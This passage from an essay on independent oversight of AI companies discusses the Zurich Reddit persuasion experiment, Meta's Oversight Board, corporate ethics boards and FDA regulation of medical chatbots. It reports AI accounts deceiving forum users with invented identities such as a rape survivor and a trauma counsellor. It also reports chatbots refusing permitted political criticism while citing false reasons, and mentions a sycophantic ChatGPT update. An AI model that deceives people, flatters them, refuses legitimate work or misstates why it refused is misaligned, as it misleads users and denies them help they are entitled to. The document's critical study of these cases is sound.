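| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12–23%) |
| Community Aligned | The post, using a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% (2–3%) |

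The AI accounts therefore did three to six times as well as human users, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the rest had disappeared from the forum. If people who found the replies unpersuasive were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. A delta is also only a public gesture on a forum that encourages it, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious".

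Personalization added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The profiling was among the most intrusive parts of the design, and the researchers could apparently have dropped it with little effect on their main result. They also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions.

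The forum's moderators were angriest about the invented identities. Their announcement of 26 April 2025, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed an AI account that described being a victim of statutory rape at fifteen, another that posed as a trauma counsellor, and a third that claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. (The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments.) In 43 percent of the archived comments, the account claimed a social, professional or experiential identity. A language model has no first-hand experience, but about 65 percent of the comments appealed to it.

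According to the draft, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure none was harmful or unethical. If that is true, someone on the team read the rape survivor's story and saw no reason to withhold it. This is a good example of why people outside a project should set its limits.

### What the ethics committee knew and what it could do

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, about seven months before the experiment began. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. It was the only one that involved AI bots, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with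 the platform's rules.

This was good advice, and following the last part alone would have prevented the experiment, because the forum prohibits undisclosed AI comments and its moderators said later that they would have refused a request. But the committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the university said that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The researchers still cited an approval number when they wrote to the moderators, and their draft describes the study as approved by the committee, which would have led readers to assume that the committee was satisfied.

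According to the CMV Mod Team, the Zurich committee had authorized "values based arguments", and the researchers later switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. The researchers pointed to a provision that lets them apply for a group of studies together before settling the details of each. An American IRB would normally have had to approve such a change first. The Zurich committee had reviewed an outline and apparently had no routine way of learning about later changes.

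It is also unclear who was responsible for the experiment. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so no Zurich staff or students were working on it while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator, neither of whom the university has named, were different people.

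The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The committee replied that it had no legal power to do so. The university initially held that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. Within days of the public announcement, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologized. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". The committee promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

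The researchers maintained that the bot "did little harm", but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried more about the forum, which depends on members believing that they are arguing with people. The researchers' draft reports that no user raised a suspicion that the accounts were AI, which indirectly supports her worry. A board that considers only the individuals who received replies could miss damage to the forum.

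### Whether a better committee would have stopped it

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst explained how she would have reviewed the Reddit study. She said that to proceed without consent, researchers should show that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method would answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth it. They should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before working there. The moderators would have refused, so the study could not have gone ahead in the form it took.

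Hurst was less confident about the false identities. A bot posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but she admitted she might not have predicted that a bot would do this. I think a reviewer of AI has an advantage here over a reviewer of most other experiments.

The committee could have asked the team to run its system on old posts and submit a few hundred of the replies, without publishing any on the forum. Roughly two in five comments used invented identities, so even a small sample would almost certainly have revealed them.

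The researchers justified secrecy by arguing that earlier studies relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being watched. That is a real limitation, but the question could be studied in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, without posting anything there. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people agreed to take part and then held a text conversation with either a human or an AI, without knowing which. The Oxford Internet Institute's ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. People can evidently consent to a study even when researchers withhold a fact that would spoil the results. This design cannot reproduce an argument with someone who doesn't know a study is going on, and under Hurst's tests researchers would have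 to explain why they need that.

### Two different failures

No board with authority over Facebook's experiment ever examined it. In Zurich, a committee examined the plan for the Reddit experiment and identified much of what was wrong with it, but could not require changes. These failures need different remedies. Wider jurisdiction would have brought Facebook's experiment before a board, but if that board could only give advice, as in Zurich, Facebook could have ignored it.

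Binding powers would have helped in Zurich only if they had covered the experiment the researchers actually ran. The committee would also have needed rules requiring researchers to report changes and specifying who takes over supervision when a researcher leaves. Both cases involved such a handover, with Cornell treating the experiment as Facebook's and Zurich treating its own as belonging to people who no longer worked there. A review body for AI products would face the same difficulty whenever one company builds a model and another deploys it.

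### The case against reviewing company experiments

Meyer objects that this kind of review burdens only companies that study their practices. A chief executive might worry that employees are saving too little for retirement, and think a letter about their colleagues' savings could help. If she sent the letter to everyone, nobody would expect her to get informed consent. If she sent it to a random half of them and compared the results, some people would object that she was experimenting on her staff. But sending it to everyone also imposes an untested practice, on twice as many people, and she would never find out whether it worked. Meyer calls people's greater unease about the comparison the "A/B illusion".

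Extending the Common Rule to companies could give them a reason to label their experiments as quality improvement and stop publishing them, so the public would learn less about how products affect people. Meyer also doubts that IRBs are good enough to copy, partly because many members have little expertise in ethics or in the methods they review.

The objection is persuasive when a company could reasonably adopt either version for everyone. Facebook's experiment comes fairly close to this, because it was not obvious beforehand whether a more cheerful feed would make people feel better or worse. The Zurich experiment does not, because nobody was choosing between two acceptable ways of running the forum. Without the experiment, its users would not have encountered a fake rape survivor. Meyer's own conditions help to separate such cases, since she considers random assignment a problem when there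 is good evidence beforehand that one group will fare worse, or when people have a right to make the choice themselves. She also accepts that basic research needs more justification than product testing, because its subjects bear the risks while the benefits mostly go to other people.

Another reply is to review the practice whether or not the company measures its effects. Meyer describes a casino experiment that shows why. Gary Loveman, then running the Caesars casinos, suspected that gamblers could not tell a slot machine that kept 5 percent of their money from one that kept 7 percent. He put both kinds on the floor, found that customers played them equally often, and moved every machine to 7 percent. A board that reviewed only the experiment would have considered a few machines for a limited time, but not the permanent change, which cost customers far more. Similarly, if OpenAI had needed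 outside approval to A/B test its sycophantic update but not to release it, the company would have had a reason to skip the test.

Reviewing practices as well as experiments would remove the penalty Meyer describes, but it would create far more work. Calo's fast track for harmless projects would be essential, and someone would have to check that companies were not using it for everything. Consent could reduce some of this work. Meyer suggests separate terms for research, with a short quiz to check that people have understood them, and early trials on customers who opt in. This works less well if every major company demands the same agreement, because people then have no alternative.

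Meyer still recommends that companies try something like the IRB process, involving professional ethicists and ordinary users, because the person most invested in a project is poorly suited to judge its risks. Some already do. The genetic testing company 23andMe has sent most of its research to an outside IRB since about 2009. Facebook responded to the 2014 criticism with staff training, several checkpoints, and a standing group of five employees to consider the hardest cases. But Meyer notes that company review boards almost always just advise management, which ordinarily has the final say.

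## Meta's Oversight Board and other boards set up by companies

The Oversight Board can overrule Facebook's management within narrow limits, whereas the company's standing group of five employees could only advise it. Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, launched the board in 2019 after several crises, and the board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Few companies have given outsiders a binding say over any of their decisions, and some of the board's members now want AI companies to adopt the same arrangement.

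### How the Oversight Board works

Meta pays for the board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take back what it has paid in. Meta appoints the trustees, who oversee a company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta also picked the first four co-chairs and chose the other founding members with them. The board now selects its own members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

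A case usually starts when a user who has used up Meta's own appeals asks the board to review the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can refer cases too. Users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and a committee of board members chose a tiny number that were difficult and likely to matter to many other people. A five-member panel drafts each ruling, and a majority of the whole board must approve it. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless that would break the law. It should also apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where it can.

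The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's wider rules. Meta has to respond to these publicly but may decline them. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

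The board judges posts against Meta's own rules and international human rights law, chiefly Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Article 19 allows a restriction on speech only if the rule is clear, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction goes no further than the aim requires. The covenant binds governments rather than companies, but under UN principles on business, companies should respect human rights too. In one case, Meta had removed a post with an Iranian protest slogan that literally calls for the death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. The board overturned the removal because protesters commonly use the slogan to mean "down with Khamenei".

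### What the board's record measures

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta reports a similar number of recommendations. Turner (2026) writes in the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 by the end of 2025.

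The 75 percent figure gives every recommendation equal weight, so translating Meta's rules into Punjabi, which the board asked for in 2021, counts as much as changing how the company treats heads of government. The figure also combines full and partial adoption, and may include changes Meta would have made anyway. A board could raise the figure by asking for things it expected Meta to accept. There is no particular sign that this has happened, but it would be impossible to tell from the figure alone.

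Results for users would be better evidence, and Meta has published a few. At the board's urging, Meta improved the notices it sends when it removes a post that a government has reported as illegal. Turner reports that notification rates rose over one year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

The count also leaves out decisions Meta makes without the board. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board's rulings had, and the board had no power to block them. Three months later, the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and recommended that the company assess their effects on human rights.

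Getting evidence has also been difficult. In 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The board had learned the system's size mainly because a whistleblower leaked documents to the press.

### Testing chatbots on political speech

The board began to move into AI through its ordinary work, deciding its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement in 2025. In *What We're Working on Next* (2026), co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that the board would produce more guidance for the whole industry and press for safeguards in the design of language models.

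The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July, was its first evaluation of language models. The board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether laws against criticizing a government affect what the models will write about that government, even for people who live elsewhere. It therefore sent its requests from an internet address in Australia, mostly to servers in the United States.

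The requests concerned ten governments. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as repressive, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive. The board based this division on ratings by Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. It asked the models for flyers and poems criticizing each government or its leader, for opinions on whether people should support or protest against them, and for satire that referred to violence.

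On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticizing permissive governments and 34 percent of requests for those criticizing repressive ones. For example, PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China.

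The results for opinions were less clear. The models declined to give one about equally often for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments. They were also more likely to tell users not to protest against repressive ones, often citing the danger to the protester. That may be good advice for someone in Bangkok, and it is different from refusing to write the flyer.

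Some refusals came with reasons that were probably untrue. Models cited a general policy against criticizing named world leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump. The Oversight Board points out that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause. The cause could be the training data, later training that shapes how a model responds, a deliberate restriction, or a mixture of these.

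The board used a small number of prompts and did not intend its findings to judge any particular version. Each group had five countries, so one or two unusual ones could shift an average considerably. Some of the models were also old by then, including Claude Opus 4, which the board quotes at length and which came out in May 2025. The difference is still large enough that the developers should explain it. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), an outside commentary, treats it as a real problem, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's more speculative worry that companies secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons.

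The board then looked for government pressure by sending freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, as Asare-Kyei (2026) describes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. It asked whether they had tried to obtain users' prompts or to change what models produce. No agency supplied the information. Asare-Kyei, another board member, counts all of these responses as refusals, but most of the agencies said that they had no such information or no relevant policy, and some of those answers may be true. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding relevant information, which is more suggestive but doesn't prove that there was government pressure.

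This was useful research, but universities and newspapers do similar work. Unlike them, the board can make Meta obey a ruling, but it had no such power here. It asked AI companies to publish the government requests they receive, and to tell users when a law or official pressure is the reason for a refusal. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have no agreement with the board and can ignore the board's requests. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board Says Leading AI Models Might Be Restricting Free Expression*, saw the project as part of the board's attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta.

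### What a case about a chatbot would be

A Facebook post is fixed, and other people can usually see it. If the board finds that Meta was wrong to delete a post, Meta can put it back. This remains largely true as Meta uses more AI to moderate posts, because a post that a model removed is as easy to restore as one that a person removed. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asks for independent oversight of this shift, and the board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research to guide other companies too. The board's existing procedure is well suited to overseeing AI moderation.

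A chatbot's reply is harder to judge in this way because it is usually private, and the model may answer the same question differently a minute later. Suppose a user appeals because a chatbot refused to write a protest flyer about the king of Thailand. The board could order the company to supply the flyer, but by then the protest would be over and the user would probably have written it himself. A refusal is generally less serious than a deletion because the user can still say what he wanted with a bit more effort. It becomes more serious if most of the available models refuse, or if the user can't tell that the model has left something out.

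For some harms, a board would do better to review the whole conversation than a single reply. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 mostly harmed people who talked to it for a long time, and a single reply might have looked kind. But a board would need permission to read the conversation, and it would have to decide how to handle hundreds of pages about somebody's marriage or mental health. The Oversight Board publishes reasons for its decisions on posts, but doing the same for conversations would be difficult without exposing the person concerned.

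Relying on complaints would also distort the choice of cases. People notice and resent a chatbot's refusals. But a user is unlikely to appeal after a chatbot persuades them that they have made a great discovery in physics, and someone a chatbot has defamed in a stranger's private conversation will probably never find out. A board that waited for appeals might push companies towards fewer refusals while hearing very little about flattery or dependence.

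The most promising thing for a board to review is a pattern of behaviour that anyone can test, which is roughly what the July report examined. Starting from a few complaints, a board could have its staff send the model several hundred similar requests and rule on the difference in refusal rates. It could then order the company to explain the difference, reduce it by a set date and let the board test again. Such an order would intrude much further into the company's business than an order to restore a post. Retraining a model to stop one kind of refusal can also change its other behaviour, so the company would need to repeat its safety tests, and the board would have to accept that the fix would sometimes be worse than the original problem.

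Account bans are easier to review, because banning someone from a chatbot is a specific decision about one person, and the company can reverse it. The board has for the first time taken up Meta's approach to disabling accounts, so reviewing chatbot bans would be a modest extension. Such reviews would cover only a small part of what worries people about chatbots.

The Oversight Board has issued fewer than one ruling a week since it began, out of millions of possible cases. The low number matters less than it might seem, because courts also settle general questions through a few cases. But judges and officials can read a court's reasoning and use it to guide their own decisions. A company has to turn a ruling about a chatbot into training data, instructions or filters, and somebody then has to check that the model behaves differently. The board would need many more engineers for this than it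 has needed for posts.

Its legal standard would also need to be adapted. Freedom of expression includes a right to seek and receive information, which fits the flyers well enough. It is less useful for judging a chatbot that gives poor medical advice or keeps a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning. Human rights law also includes rights to health and privacy, and special protection for children, but the board's expertise comes from cases about speech. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and the company removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. The board had little chance of finding that document because it ruled on appeals about posts.

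### Money, remit and independence

Yoshino and Lemos propose three conditions for a body that oversees an AI company. The overseers should be independent and come from many parts of the world. They should apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a constitution to which it has committed itself in advance. And they should publish their decisions with reasons, along with the company's responses. More specifically, they want:

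- funding that the company cannot revoke;
- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change;
- a clear division between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both.

The Oversight Board only partly meets these conditions. Meta cannot withdraw money it has already given, but it decides whether to give more, and a board whose money runs out in two years may well have that in mind. Nobody has shown that this has softened a ruling. Funding is probably the smaller problem, because it has known remedies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would combine several years of funding and access to models in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators who work inside AI companies raise a similar concern, and the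 AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would rule out paying them based on their findings.

Meta's control of the board's remit is a more serious problem. Meta, the trustees and the board must all agree to any change in the board's charter, so Meta can veto an extension of the board's powers to Meta's ranking software, chatbots or product launches. Members can judge a post independently but have no say over the system that showed it to millions of people. An AI company that copied this design could let outsiders rule on individual refusals while keeping every release decision for itself.

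A different design gives outsiders power over who runs the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares and uses them to elect directors, who now form a majority of its board. In principle, this gives the trust influence over every decision the company makes. But Yoshino and Lemos complain that the trust operates in almost complete secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, the trustees serve only a year at a time, and shareholders can override it using powers that are poorly understood. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's argument that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude has no means of enforcement and doesn't recognize the rights of its users.

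Board members have continued to campaign for independent oversight of AI. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), an essay for Just Security, draws on experience at the board to consider what effective oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A company likewise has to give up control before it knows which decision it will want to make itself. On 1 October 2026 the board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026), an open letter to the people building AI. The board has an interest here because AI companies could become its next funders. That is a reason to check the proposals against its record, enough of which is public to do so.

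In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, in which each company names who can stop a system and says whether that person has ever done so, or has at least rehearsed it under independent observation. They observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They treat a power that nobody has used or tested as a mere claim. The Oversight Board passes this test for posts, because Meta has repeatedly carried out the board's rulings against it, but there is nothing yet to test for chatbots.

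Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three stages of reform. A company first publishes who holds its powers, then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop it, and finally becomes subject to a law that makes the arrangement permanent. The Oversight Board is at the second stage. A contract can be quick to set up and can apply across borders more easily than a statute. But it binds only the companies that sign it, and those that most need oversight may be the least likely to sign.

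### Boards that can only advise

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so for the time being. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Soon afterwards a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced, without first consulting the board, that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools.

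Nine members resigned in June 2022, and Axon paused its project to put armed drones in schools. The members got roughly what they wanted, but the board lost most of its membership. Resignation is the strongest sanction available to advisers, and they can use it only once. It works best when the dispute is public and easy to understand, as it was with armed drones in schools. A resignation over a language model's refusal rate might not make the news.

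Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, before it had given any advice. The closure followed protests over two appointees, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company. It would have been wiser to let outside organizations nominate some of the members, because a company that picks them all has to defend each choice alone.

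OpenAI formed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight members who mostly study psychology, psychiatry or the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI said at the time that it would remain responsible for its own decisions. On the same day, Sam Altman announced that, starting in December, ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council's members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI discussed it with them in January 2026. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks.

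OpenAI had already postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The council was not solely responsible, because staff and investors had also objected and the company was cutting back on side projects. But the council's advice was specific and came early enough to matter. It would have been more useful if OpenAI had published it, since users and regulators learned of the disagreement only because somebody told a reporter.

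OpenAI has another body with more formal power. The Decoder reports that its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. However, an essay in Just Security notes that the committee's decisions are not public, and that OpenAI still added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The committee may have examined those features carefully and found them acceptable, but outsiders cannot tell, so they cannot judge how much its power to delay releases matters.

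Even a board with full legal authority may fail if everyone else in the company opposes it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors, which had a duty to a nonprofit mission rather than to investors, dismissed CEO Sam Altman because the directors believed he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, begins with the dismissal and argues that teams with a public mission inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. OpenAI's directors were formally about as independent as anyone could be, but they lacked allies and a public explanation that might have won them some.

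### Review boards inside ordinary organizations

Less famous boards may be better models for companies that only use AI. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who build, study or check AI systems in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked with an internal committee that reviews algorithms, which the paper calls an algorithm review board. These eight included everyone interviewed from the health sector and from financial companies.

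| Sector | How the board decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | It has no decision power | Not specified |
| Technology | It has no decision power | Not yet settled |
| Health | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems found before deployment |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Not yet settled |
| Health | The co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews done and their outcomes |
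| Health | It has no decision power | Not specified |
| Finance | Consensus | Findings that are overdue for a fix |
| Finance | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards can withhold approval, and all five are in health or finance. The only technology company with a board gave it no power to make decisions, but required at least one member with a technical background and one who understood the social side of technology. Three other interviewees from the technology sector thought a board would be promising where they worked.

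The boards also differ in how much they review. The finance boards and some of the health boards review every algorithm, with more scrutiny for the riskier ones. Others only read documents, or wait for developers to request a review. Several interviewees wanted the board to be involved from the planning stage, when changes are easier to make. Some boards of a dozen or more people assign each review to three or four members, which is a sensible response to the complaint that committees are slow.

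Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. On the other three, including both finance boards, serving was part of members' jobs. None of the 17 interviewees described an institutional review board as enough for AI, and one limitation they raised was that such boards cover only research.

According to Hadley and colleagues, a board works best when leaders support it and when it connects with the organization's existing checks. The greatest obstacle was tension with making money. These are the opinions of only 17 people, interviewed in 2023, out of 35 the researchers approached. Nobody compared organizations with and without boards to see which caused less harm, and four of the eight boards had no settled measure of their own success. Among the measures in use, a count of problems found before deployment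 is somewhat informative, but an absence of public failures may only mean that nobody noticed them.

The pattern is still plausible. Supervisors already expect banks to check their models, so an executive who overrules a bank's model reviewers may have to explain why to somebody outside the bank. A chatbot company that sets up a board from scratch usually has nobody outside with that role, so the board depends mostly on the support of the company's leaders. Axon's board had that support for about four years.

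## Medical chatbots under the FDA and in Utah's staged pilots

Since 1938, drug companies in the United States have had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a similar federal agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He thought criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough to deal with the harms of complex algorithms. He wanted the agency to have expert staff and political independence, and to review some products before they went on sale.

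The agency would sort algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could make companies disclose information about a product and restrict how people used it. It could keep the riskiest products off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Tutt (2016), in a blog post also called *An FDA for Algorithms*, gave self-driving cars as an example of software that might need such trials.

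Tutt suggested a possible scale of complexity with five types:

- type 0 follows fixed instructions;
- type 1 has some randomness, but people can easily predict and explain it;
- type 2 behaves in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain;
- type 3 can pass a Turing test, which means that people who talk to it cannot tell it from a human;
- type 4 can repeatedly improve itself.

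Tutt chose a drug regulator as his model because drugs pose some of the same problems as algorithms. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes his comparison between complex drugs and "black-box" algorithms. Chemists may not know exactly how a drug works, or which patients it will hurt, but the FDA can still judge it by what happens to people in trials. The harm may also be slow and hard to trace. Someone who has a stroke can rarely prove that a pill caused it, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for testing the pill beforehand. Tutt also noted that Congress had expanded the FDA's powers after disasters, and he hoped that software would not need a disaster of its own. The 1938 law followed the deaths of about a hundred people who had taken a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent.

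The complexity scale is the least convincing part. In a 2025 experiment, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they picked the actual human, so an ordinary chatbot may already be type 3. An insulin dose calculator would be type 0, but a mistake in it could kill someone. Potential for harm is a much better basis for choosing what to review. The AI Now Institute also warns that this style of regulation could turn into "check-box certification" and give industry a chance to capture the regulator.

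### How a chatbot becomes a medical device

Something like Tutt's agency already exists for medical software. The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software can be a device. Whether a chatbot is a device depends on its intended use. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this test to mental health, where the devices are digital products whose makers intend them to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition.

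The FDA judges what a product is intended for largely from the maker's labels, advertising and other public claims. Two chatbots built on the same language model can therefore have different legal status. One advertised as a treatment for depression is a medical device, while one that only offers to help people relax and sleep well is probably a "wellness" product. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.

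This gives companies an incentive to claim less. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot used by about 1.5 million people, shut down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization, especially for a version that used a large language model. People could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which had no such authorization. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, most available AI mental health tools are outside FDA regulation. A user in distress may not notice the difference between a wellness chatbot and a medical one.

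FDA review is often lighter than the trials Tutt proposed. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may not require a new trial on patients. The highest-risk devices need full approval, normally with clinical evidence. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In* counts more than 1,200 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by about the end of 2025, none for mental health. Most analyse medical images, and the great majority were authorized because they were equivalent to an existing device. The maker of a chatbot that conducts therapy would have trouble finding an equivalent already on sale.

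As with drugs, the FDA's decisions on devices are binding, and makers' fees cover part of the cost of review. The agency can also order the recall of a dangerous device, and some proposals would extend this power to companion chatbots.

### Getting changes approved in advance

The FDA can already approve a procedure for updating a medical device along with the device itself. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA calls the procedure a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without a new application, as long as the device keeps the same intended use.

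Suppose the FDA has authorized a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. When a user seems suicidal, the chatbot passes the conversation to a nurse, but it sometimes misses people who write in slang. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the part of the software that recognizes these messages, up to four times a year. The plan might require the maker to:

1. collect new messages from users who have agreed to this, and have two clinicians label each one;
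2. set aside 400 messages that express suicidal thoughts, and keep them out of the training data;
3. test the retrained version on those 400, and release it only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is below 5 percent;
4. check that false alarms have not increased and that the chatbot's other answers have not got worse;
5. release the update to a twentieth of users for two weeks, with the old version ready to restore.

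If the new version misses 8 of the 400 messages, its miss rate is 2 percent and the interval reaches about 4 percent, so the maker can go ahead. If it misses 14, the maker has to keep the old version, because the interval reaches nearly 6 percent even though the rate is only 3.5 percent. The maker also could not use the plan to offer the chatbot to fifteen-year-olds, however good the test results were, because that would be a new intended use.

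The maker would need new test messages for each version it tested. If it kept trying new versions on the same 400 messages, a bad one would eventually pass by luck. If each bad version had a 5 percent chance of passing, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass in fourteen independent attempts.

Such a plan suits small, expected changes. It would have helped less with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI had no test for flattery to include in such a plan. If the chatbot runs on another company's language model, that company might replace the model, and the chatbot would then behave differently even though its maker had changed nothing. The maker would need a contract that keeps the approved version available.

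### The FDA's committee on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025, the FDA consulted the outside experts on its Digital Health Advisory Committee about chatbots that provide mental health treatment. The committee's role is to give advice, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025). The meeting left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

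The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy to adults with major depression. It asked about the benefits and risks, what evidence the chatbot's maker should provide, and what the maker should monitor after release. The agency then asked about other versions of the chatbot, including one sold without a prescription, one for people without a diagnosis, one that made the diagnosis itself, and one that treated children.

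This was a sensible way to put the question, because most of the variations remove someone who might notice the chatbot failing. A doctor who prescribes it will probably ask about it at the next appointment, but when a patient downloads it alone, nobody is responsible for asking.

ICT Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members saw significant promise in these tools for psychiatric patients. They also warned about how susceptible people are to what an AI tells them, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use. Members generally wanted good comparison groups in trials, a way to reach a human in a crisis, and more caution with children.

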